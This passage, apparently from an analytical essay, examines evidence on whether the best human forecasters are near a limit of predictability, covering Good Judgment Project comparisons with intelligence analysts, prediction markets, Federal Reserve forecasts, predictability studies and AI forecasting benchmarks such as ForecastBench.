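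If superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, experts or a prediction market, this shows only that the other group had room to improve. A tie could be more informative, because two very different methods might get the same score if both had reached the same limit, though their forecasts would then also have to be similar. If the methods have the same average score but often disagree, averaging their forecasts would improve on both, so neither was at the ceiling. If their forecasts nearly always agree, both may be at the ceiling, or they may rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes.

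### The 30% claim

The best-known comparison is the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The earliest known public source is David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, *More Chatter Than Needed*, which argued that the US National Security Agency collected too much data. An unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project had told Ignatius that its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages.

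The claim changed as it spread. Reason's *Crowd Intelligence* repeats an NPR report that applied the figure to one volunteer, Elaine Rich, a pharmacist in her 60s. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander wrote that teams of superforecasters had done 30% better than professional CIA analysts. Mellers and her colleagues also attributed the result to superforecasters in a 2017 paper.

A 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal website where analysts traded on the outcomes of the same questions. The study was never formally published. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the comparison covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The GJP's best method had 34.7% less error than the analysts' market.

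Goldstein's results can't be the source of Ignatius's figure, because fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when the column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that Ignatius might have seen the previous year's results, but they don't know. They also confirm that the GJP method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. Nobody has published a direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts.

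### People or aggregation

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, asked whether the GJP won because its people were better or because it combined their forecasts better. Goldstein's study had tested several ways of combining the GJP's forecasts, with very different results:

| GJP method | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | Notably worse |
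| Prediction market | About equal |
| Best algorithm | 34.7% less error |

The best algorithm, called "All Surveys Logit", combined recent forecasts from people who stated probabilities, giving more weight to forecasters with better track records, more expertise and higher test scores. It then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts had only a prediction market to combine their forecasts. Leech and Yagudin think the same algorithm might have improved the analysts' forecasts dramatically and closed much of the gap.

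The comparison also favoured the GJP in two smaller ways. Goldstein and his colleagues picked the best algorithm after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it. The GJP's volunteers also competed on the study's accuracy measure, while the analysts competed under the market's own scoring rule.

This critique is right that the study doesn't show individual superforecasters beating individual analysts. But it probably overstates the effect of aggregation, because an algorithm that gives more weight to people with good records partly selects better forecasters. The algorithm could also draw on superforecasters, who didn't have their own prediction market until the following year. The GJP market that tied with the analysts therefore probably consisted mainly of ordinary forecasters.

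The following year provides a better comparison. Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no significant difference between the superforecasters' new market and All Surveys Logit, the method that had beaten the analysts' market by about a third. This suggests that a market of superforecasters would also have beaten a market of analysts by a wide margin. Similarly, AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the GJP led the analysts' market by about as much as superforecasters led the GJP's own market. The evidence is indirect because it combines results from different years and questions, and a difference that isn't significant could still be real.

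Even this wouldn't show that amateurs are better than professionals, because Tetlock and Mellers had selected superforecasters for accuracy from thousands of people, while the analysts had not been selected in this way. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, adds that analysts tend to specialise but could trade on any question. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading casually on the price of the rouble.

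It remains true that selected volunteers with a good algorithm for combining their forecasts clearly beat a market of unselected analysts. The analysts' market therefore had a lot of room for improvement, even though its traders had access to classified information.

The tie between the two markets is more relevant to the question of a ceiling. Secret information may add little on questions like these, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of geopolitics is unpredictable. Or the analysts may have had useful secrets and failed to use them. Ruhl notes that a classified market can have only a few traders, which makes its prices less reliable, and cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information. If the two markets' prices often differed, averaging them would have beaten both. Outsiders can't easily check this because much of the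 data is classified.

Intelligence agencies do not normally use prediction markets to make forecasts, and the accuracy of their ordinary reports is even less certain. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, the US agencies do not systematically score their estimates. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to measure the reports' accuracy in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They asked five analysts to state their own forecasts, read the reports, and then state the probabilities that the reports implied. The analysts' prediction market was significantly more accurate than these implied forecasts.

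Mandel (2019) disputes the result in the commentary *Too soon to tell*. The readers whose own forecasts were best also attributed the best forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The study may therefore have measured the readers' judgment as much as the reports' accuracy.

### Experts against simple rules

The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* forecast so poorly that beating them shows very little about the human ceiling. He typically asked them whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same, and compared their answers with mechanical rules, some of which assumed that recent trends would continue. He found no subject on which people clearly beat these crude extrapolations, and more sophisticated statistical models did better still.

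Tetlock describes the experts' overconfidence in Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*. When they were 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. Suppose an expert says 85% for events that happen 65% of the time. The expected Brier score is then

0.65 × 0.35 + (0.85 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.27

This score is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Correcting their confidence alone would reduce it to about 0.23.

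An extrapolation rule uses only a small part of the information that an expert has, so if the rule wins, the expert must have been using the rest badly. In the 1980s, comparing professional pundits' forecasts with simple extrapolations from past figures could have shown that the pundits were not the limit of forecasting ability. If a simple rule beat a team of superforecasters, it would likewise show that the team could improve, but the team could then adopt the rule as one of its "simple automated tools".

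In the Edge interview, Tetlock says that political analysts found it very hard to do appreciably better than chance more than about a year ahead. This is poor evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible, because the analysts also kept losing to simple rules, which means much of their error was avoidable. Most GJP questions closed within a year, so superforecasters' success in that tournament doesn't show whether long-range forecasting is possible either.

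According to Leech, who checked the book's appendix, its "dilettantes" were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. A Latin America specialist answering questions about the Soviet Union would count as one. The word is therefore misleading in the common claim that the book proves experts are no better than dilettantes. Both groups did far better than undergraduates, so the study shows that narrow specialisation added little, not that any intelligent amateur can match an expert.

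### Superforecasters and specialists

Few studies directly compare specialists with forecasters who have good records. The Institute for Progress's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* concludes that the top forecasters seem slightly better than specialists, but that the available studies don't support a huge advantage for forecasters in general. In the best study Leech and Yagudin found, which concerned public health, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In an unpublished extension that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of professionals, the forecasters led by about 3%.

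Health professionals and generalists approach a question about an epidemic quite differently, so this near-tie could reflect a common ceiling. It could also be a coincidence. The professionals may know more about how diseases spread, while the forecasters may be less noisy and better at turning what they know into probabilities. In that case, combining the two groups should beat either alone. Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, argues in a reply to Leech and Yagudin that superforecasters and experts get the best results together.

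The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and experts together in 2022. The institute wanted to set out clearly what each group believed about catastrophic risks, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Most of the questions were about the distant future, but the institute scored those that had answers by 2025 and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups.

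Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts scored badly, with Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the specialists.

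This result is more useful to the AI Futures Project than a victory over pundits, because here superforecasters did worse. The specialists apparently knew or understood something that the superforecasters could have used. The tournament asked participants to discuss their reasons with each other, so the superforecasters had a chance to hear the specialists' case. However, the AI questions were closely related. If progress is faster than expected, a forecaster is likely to be too low on all of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. In addition, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitics, where nobody has shown that specialists have a similar advantage.

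### Prediction polls and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. Someone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and a formula combines them.

In a study published by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in 2017, the Good Judgment Project (GJP) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a prediction poll and compared their forecasts on 261 questions over two years. The market beat a simple average of the poll's forecasts. But forecasts from teams beat the market when an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and more accurate forecasters, then recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

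Elite teams had a larger lead. INSEAD Knowledge's *Price wise forecasting* reports that teams of the top 2% of forecasters beat prediction markets by 20 to 35%. But those markets were small, and many of the questions had few traders. Leech and Yagudin think low volume and poor incentives help explain why polls have beaten markets so far. A market with millions of dollars at stake on each question would be a harder test.

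The GJP's researchers also found it much harder to improve their markets than their polls. Leech and Yagudin quote Mellers and Tetlock as saying that improving markets had proved "stubbornly hard". The polls' success on the same questions shows that a method can stop improving well before its users reach the limit of what they can learn, so the markets' results alone would have been misleading evidence of a ceiling.

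*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers, 2024) compared elite forecasters in team polls with elite forecasters in a prediction market. The market used an automated trader that always offered a price, so it kept working when few people wanted to trade. The two methods were statistically tied, which is the strongest hint that they share a ceiling.

This tie suggests that the choice between a market and a poll matters little once the forecasters are good enough. It fits the evidence that superforecasters had already shared most of what they knew, leaving an algorithm little to add. But the two groups came from the same tournament, had similar habits and read the same public news, so they could easily have had the same blind spots.

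Superforecasters have also done better than markets outside the GJP. *The copier line* compares the superforecasters' median answer with the market price on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets. The superforecasters' Brier score was better by 0.017, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). The prices were public, so superforecasters could use them as a starting point. The result shows that the prices could be improved on, but it doesn't show that superforecasters would have done better than the market without seeing its prices.

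### Federal Reserve decisions

Superforecasters can be tested against much larger markets on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Traders use futures contracts to bet on or insure against changes in interest rates, and analysts convert the prices into probabilities. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures in 2024 and 2025. Joel Suss, the journalist who wrote it, thought their lead looked "less fluky" as the data accumulated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in publicising this result, but the newspaper did the analysis.

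Good Judgment has itself compared superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* used daily forecasts for 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks, each giving probabilities for a rise, a cut and no change in interest rates. Superforecasters did better, scoring 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126 when scores were averaged first within each meeting and then across meetings. These scores cover three possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores elsewhere. Superforecasters also did better on 76% of the 1,756 days, but the days aren't independent, because one good judgment made two months before a meeting could account for sixty of them.

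Relative accuracy can also make a small lead look large. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) projected that superforecasters would be about twice as accurate as both futures and Polymarket that year if the Federal Reserve cut rates in December, which it did. Before the September 2025 meeting, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve cut rates, giving superforecasters a perfect Brier score of 0, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 on a yes-or-no question. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85.

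If the right probability at every meeting were 92%, a forecaster who rounded it up to 100% would be overconfident each time. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so this forecaster would still have a 51% chance (0.92⁸) of a perfect year and about a 14% chance of three in a row. Superforecasters' three-year lead is therefore better evidence than one good year, but a few surprises could still reverse it.

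Good Judgment gives other examples of superforecasters resisting an overreaction. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders became much more confident that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and the increases continued. This suggests that even a large market can be noisy, although Good Judgment sells forecasts and is likely to choose examples that favour its forecasters.

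In 2026 the Financial Times added an AI forecasting system to the comparison. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper tested the system on interest rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to stop it from using information from after each forecast date. The system did about as well as the market. Harford also reports that AI systems predict these decisions about as well as the market.

The tie between the AI system and the futures market is weak evidence that different methods share a ceiling, because the system may have been following the market. By its own explanation, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers" to forecast the April 2026 meeting. A forecaster who copies the market will tie with it, whatever the ceiling is. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet tell when the market was wrong.

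*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared forecasts from the prediction market Kalshi with those of professional economists and financial markets. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street's, Study Says* (2026) reports that Kalshi was "roughly consistent" with the professionals on interest rate decisions. According to Fortune (2026), much of what advantage Kalshi had came from one meeting in September 2024, when the Federal Reserve made an unusually large cut.

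Kalshi's traders and Wall Street's economists work separately but hear the same speeches by Federal Reserve officials, who usually signal their intentions before a meeting. The two groups' forecasts could agree because little else is knowable, or because both interpret the signals in the same way. Superforecasters' lead over futures and Polymarket suggests that someone reading the same public signals could do better, which favours the second explanation. If the lead is real, the consensus among markets and professionals was below the ceiling, though perhaps by only a few hundredths of a point on Karvetski's figures.

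## Attempts to measure how predictable events are

Several researchers have tried to measure how predictable events are, rather than how forecasters compare with one another. They usually check whether better data and more complex methods still make predictions more accurate. If a simple method does almost as well as the best one available, there may be little more that anyone could predict.

### Sports and films

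Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, almost 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of games in the past. A slightly better model also used each team's record over its last 16 games:

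chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visiting team's win rate) / 2

If the home team had won 12 of those games and the visitors had won 8, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance of winning.

The researchers reported root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For yes-or-no questions, squaring this number gives the Brier score. The Las Vegas betting market scored 0.21, the model with team records 0.22, and the 58% rule 0.24. A poll that paid people three cents per prediction and required no knowledge of football also scored 0.22. For predictions of the winning margin, the market had an error of 13.3 points, the model with team records 13.7 (3% higher), and the 58% rule 14.5.

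Gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in Nevada in 2008, so anyone who could predict games much better than the market had a strong reason to do it. Goel and colleagues tried to improve the market's predictions by adjusting them according to which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. This is good evidence that public information about a football game allows only slightly better predictions than a simple formula gives.

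For films, the researchers predicted opening-weekend revenue. The crudest model predicted the average, $8.1 million, for every film and was typically off by a factor of almost seven. A model that used the numbers of cinema screens and web searches for each film was off by a factor of about 2.0, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, by about 1.9. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the market's error was 6% smaller than that model's. Cinemas give more screens to films they expect to do well, so the model's screen counts already reflected a forecast by people in the industry.

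Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". They thought the pattern might extend to politics, because both statistically corrected polls and a model based on a single issue had beaten the best-known election market.

### Retweets

Martin and colleagues used far more data. They tried to predict how often other users would share each of 852 million tweets that contained links and were posted in February 2015. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

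The content of a tweet was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2, and the success of the user's past tweets raised it to 0.42. The best result, on a subset with complete data, was 0.48. Past success alone did nearly as well as all the information combined, so the researchers suspected that most of the remaining variation was random, though they couldn't rule out that better data would explain it.

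They then simulated a network of 7 million users, where they could calculate the ceiling exactly. Each user who received a post passed it to each contact with a fixed probability. The researchers released each post 1,000 times from the same user, with the same probability of spreading, so any differences between those runs were due to chance. When all posts were equally contagious, someone who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of at most 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious posts reach very different numbers of people from one run to the next.

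This is a true ceiling only for the simulated network. The simulation treats each decision to share a post as a random draw, while a real person shares it for reasons that a forecaster might partly know. Martin and colleagues also excluded predictions made after a post had started to spread, which are much more accurate. Tournament forecasters can usually update their forecasts as early signs appear, so they face looser limits than those on forecasts made before anything has happened.

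### Children's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams applied many methods to the same data to try to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study, including children's school grades and whether the family would face eviction (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction technique.

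The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine and had to predict outcomes at age 15. The best R² for grades was 0.19. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that results for different outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. Only 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction, so giving every family a 6% chance would already produce a Brier score of about 0.06.

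The 160 teams all reached about the same accuracy, but that may not be the ceiling. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. One girl, whom they call Bella, did much worse at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Nobody could have known this from data that stopped at age nine, but someone predicting her grades a year in advance might have.

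Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had not recorded them. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning during a difficult period, which no survey question covered. Another girl, Hennessey, had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, although the two physically fought. The teams' models could not distinguish her from a child with a mildly distant mother.

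Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error, because children who looked identical in the data later got different grades. But a better survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour, and a later one the death of Bella's father.

The teams may not have reached even the ceiling for the data they had, because they had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. A model that uses just 1,000 pieces of information, singly and in pairs, has 500,500 quantities to estimate, too many to determine from so few children. All 160 teams had this problem, so they could all have fallen well short of the best possible predictions. Lundberg and colleagues call this shortfall "learning error", which corresponds to headroom in the Brier score.

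A plateau across methods therefore shows only how well those methods can predict with those data. Superforecasters are not limited to a fixed survey, so their plateau is somewhat better evidence of a ceiling. But they have few past wars or coups to learn from, so their forecasts may also contain a lot of learning error. Lundberg and colleagues note that expert knowledge could make up for a shortage of cases, though they see no sign that anyone has such knowledge about children's lives.

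### Looking further ahead

Bella's case also shows why forecasts further into the future are less accurate, since more can happen before the answer is known. Tetlock and colleagues measured this decline in forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The Brier score rose by about 0.002 for each extra year for forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and by 0.005 for forecasts of border changes.

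Part of this rise has nothing to do with skill. Few borders change in five years and more change in 25, so even someone who always gave the correct base rate would score worse over the longer period. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring only discrimination, which is how often forecasters would give a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

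| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 98% | 97% |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 93% | 89% |
| Borders, both groups | 86% | 75% |

Forecasting 25 years ahead was hardly more difficult for the nuclear experts than forecasting five years ahead. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs the technical means and a strong motive to build a nuclear weapon, and experts can check for both, while borders change for many different reasons.

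The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Experts gave each an average chance of 71% to 75% of declaring itself a nuclear power over 25 years, while generalists gave each 51% to 54%. But the experts also gave 52% to Iran, which did not do so. Tetlock and colleagues think the experts' lead would have disappeared if Iran had declared itself a nuclear power and other countries had followed. Nobody knows how close this came to happening, so the quality of the experts' forecasts remains uncertain.

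On the questions about borders, experts scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092. This could mean that both groups were near a ceiling, but more careful forecasters might have done better. The forecasters spent little more than an hour on these questions and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Across the whole study, 65% of the answers were zero.

There are few other long-range forecasts to compare these with. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past forecasts were often too vague to score. The Good Judgment Project's comparison of forecasts made 300 and 60 days ahead shows that, within a single year, accuracy at longer range depends on the forecaster as well as the event.

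### Reeves's case for a low ceiling

In July 2026, Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote *Prediction Without Markets*, applied its findings to AI in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He argues that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A simple rule might give the better of two good sports teams a 60% chance of winning, and studying the players more closely would barely improve on that estimate. He thinks the same is true of most things people want to predict, so he expects AI to become only slightly better at forecasting than the best humans.

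The comparison with the weather is too pessimistic for the questions in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters averaged 0.093 in the Good Judgment Project, while the best betting markets scored 0.21 on football. Many of the tournament's questions were clearly more predictable than a football game. But superforecasters may have left little of that predictability unused, so Reeves could still be right about AI even if the weather comparison is wrong.

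He also says in a footnote that his claim is about the next couple of years and that a real superintelligence might be different. If a more intelligent system could pass the limit he describes, then it is not a ceiling, and he is partly predicting how fast AI will improve.

Reeves disagrees more strongly with Alexander about what a low ceiling would mean. Alexander treats forecasting as a test case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that humans are already near the limit in many fields. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception and that AI will eventually be far better than people at most other things. He compares the test to concluding that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because AI can't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

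He has a good point. If forecasters are near a ceiling because events are random, that is little evidence of a ceiling in mathematics or programming, where a correct answer exists and a better thinker can find it. It would be stronger evidence of one in persuasion or business strategy, which depend on how other people will react, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still need separate evidence for each.

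### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the markets' 3% lead on football is larger than it sounds. Using a model that accounted for which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points on the scoreboard (Alexander calls them percentage points), and switching from that model to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. The comparison is correct, but it mainly shows how little anyone can predict about football, since the model and the market together removed only about 8% of the crudest model's error.

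Alexander's better argument is that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, because nobody would watch if the result were obvious. Salary caps and drafts keep the teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage over the model with team records stayed small. Alexander finds this unconvincing, and the test does have a limited range, since even a lopsided football game is less certain than many political questions. He suggests that the worst team might beat the best one time in ten, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is below 1%.

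He then compares the two fields against a forecaster who gives 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. The sports betting markets improved on this by about 0.04. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, improved on it by 0.13, three times as much as the sports results would suggest was possible.

This shows that the limit for football doesn't apply to geopolitics, but not what the limit for geopolitics is. An improvement of 0.13 leaves the professionals with a score of about 0.12, and some or all of that could be irreducible. Guessing 50% is also a very low standard where most events don't happen. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", always answering 30% would achieve 0.04 of the 0.13 improvement.

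The differences between forecasters are a better answer to Reeves. The three-cent football poll was only about 0.01 worse than the Las Vegas market, while untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project were about 0.10 worse than superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the football poll averaged many people's answers, but skill and effort seem to matter much more in geopolitics than in football.

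### The three anchors

Alexander admits that he can't estimate the ceiling convincingly, so he offers three rough comparisons, which he calls anchors. They use his scale, which is based on Metaculus scores and sets the AI model GPT-4 at 0.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | −20 |
| Average human | 0 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
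| Samotsvety | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

One anchor is based on Reeves's own study. Alexander calculates that the best AI will reach 56 if it improves on the best humans by as much as the markets improved on simple models, though he doesn't give the steps. Reducing the professionals' root mean squared error by 3% would lower their Brier score from about 0.12 to 0.113, and reducing it by 6% would lower it to 0.106. An AI at 56 would be only slightly above Samotsvety's highest estimate. This anchor is closer to Reeves's prediction than to Alexander's own expectation that AI will far surpass top humans.

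For another anchor, Alexander supposes that the best AI will beat the Samotsvety team by as much as Samotsvety beats professional forecasters. With Samotsvety at 50, this gives

50 + (50 − 35) = 65

The figure of 50 comes from Samotsvety's website, where the team could choose which results to report. One of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic for messier conditions. That would put the limit at 40 + (40 − 35) = 45, which is lower than the score Samotsvety's record suggests it has already reached. The anchor can't be much use if one team's choice of what to publish changes the estimated limit this much.

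The calculation also estimates the size of only one improvement and doesn't explain why progress should stop there. The AI would reach 80 if another 15-point improvement followed, but it might never reach 65 if the improvements kept getting smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the 15 points above 50 also represent less real progress than the 15 points below it.

Alexander takes his last anchor from chess. When computers first beat the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the human to win again. He says the best programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds to three because they may still be improving. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Applying the same ratio to forecasting, he adds three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals to get about 85.

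The result depends even more on Samotsvety's score. The formula gives 50 + 3 × 15 = 95 if the score is 50, but only 55 if it is 40. Alexander's figure of 85 requires a score of 47.5.

A more serious weakness of the analogy is that chess has no hidden information and no chance events, so a good enough program can keep finding better moves until it plays perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that forecasting is like chess in this respect, so an estimate that assumes it is can't count as evidence against them. Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess also suits AI unusually well, because a program can practise against itself millions of times. Alexander replies, fairly, that this affects how hard it is to build a good forecaster, not how good one could be.

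All three anchors start from the best human forecasters and add something, so none of them could have shown that humans are at the ceiling. Alexander acknowledges that the numbers are rough, since he guessed some of the scores and relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. The anchors are useful for imagining different ceilings, but they don't support his 70–30 odds.

### What 4 to 12 percentage points would mean

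Alexander also translates the anchors into probabilities. He imagines a prediction market whose main traders are somewhere between professional forecasters and Samotsvety in skill, and which gives an event a 50% chance. If the event is going to happen, an AI at 56 would on average give it 54%, one at 65 would give it 56%, and one at 85 would give it 62%.

An improvement from 50% to 54% is less trivial than it sounds because it is an average. If the AI gave exactly 54% to every event that was going to happen and 46% to every event that wasn't, anyone could predict everything perfectly by checking which side of 50% it chose. A well-calibrated AI must sometimes lean the wrong way, so to average 54% it has to lean further than that when it is right.

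Suppose it answers either 64% or 36%, equally often, on questions where the market says 50%. If it is well calibrated, 64% of the events that happen will be ones to which it gave 64%, and the other 36% will be ones to which it gave 36%. Its average forecast for events that happen is then

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

So Alexander's 54% could describe an AI that estimates a chance of about two in three or one in three when the market is at 50%. The table gives similar examples for the other anchors and shows how much each AI would improve on the market's Brier score of 0.25.

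| Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Example of the AI's forecasts | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.02 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.03 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.06 |

Alexander finds even the smallest of these exciting, because he mostly consults prediction markets on questions where he already has a rough idea of the answer. He knows the chance of Anthropic being worth more than OpenAI next year isn't 10% or 90%, but he would like to know whether it is nearer 55% or 75%. An investor or a government choosing between two plans could also find such a difference useful. He adds that a better forecaster might notice risks nobody else had thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic, though he doesn't estimate how much this would be worth.

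The probabilities are questionable. Alexander doesn't explain how he converted the scores, but his results fit a rule that gives the market a score of 42.5, halfway between 35 and 50, and multiplies the market's probability by about 1.005 for each extra point. Under this rule, if the market gave a 50% chance to an event that was certain to happen, an AI with a perfect score of 100 would give it only 67%. If he used something like this, his figures are too low for evenly balanced markets, especially at high scores.

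However, many markets are close to 0% or 100%, where even a much better forecaster can gain very little, so the average improvement across a whole tournament would be smaller than on evenly balanced questions. For comparison, superforecasters beat trained teams by 0.043 across all of the Good Judgment Project's questions, a difference most people would consider meaningful.

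## AI forecasters against the best humans

No AI system clearly and repeatedly beat the best human teams in the contests of 2026. But AI systems roughly matched top forecasters on two benchmarks, and one won a public tournament.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

Each round of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half are "dataset questions" about regularly published figures. Entrants can search the web and combine several models.

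The benchmark compares AI systems with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who all made their forecasts on 21 July 2024. Current AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The copier line* reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known answers, where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, has an adjusted score of −0.022 on its own questions. Its margin over the market is 0.005 larger than the superforecasters', a difference much too small to rule out chance.

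*AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post from the AI forecasting company Lightning Rod, reported that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall on 6 July 2026. Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. It calculated that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data therefore can't distinguish the AI systems from the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate.

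The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell between April and August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put them ahead of the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. By August they had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Their score fell because the institute's scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. This rescaling doesn't affect who ranks first, but it means the leaderboard can't be used to track human skill over time.

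The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. A limited search found no results from that round.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in disputing the announcement, but its objections are specific enough to check.

*Not So Fast* objects that AI systems, which improve continuously, are being compared with a snapshot of humans from 2024. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It is unclear which side this favours. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI. But if prediction markets have become more accurate, it is harder for an AI system to beat today's prices by 0.02 than it was for superforecasters to beat 2024 prices by the same amount.

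Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both objections are partly right, because taking the median of 39 forecasts removes much of the noise but doesn't give all the forecasters the information in an article that only one of them read. Cassi's system is also a kind of crowd, since it combines forecasts from several models.

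The choice of questions is a more serious problem for anyone using ForecastBench to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about geopolitics. Good Judgment points out that even the market questions include whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. *The copier line* reports that about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a better forecaster can gain little on them.

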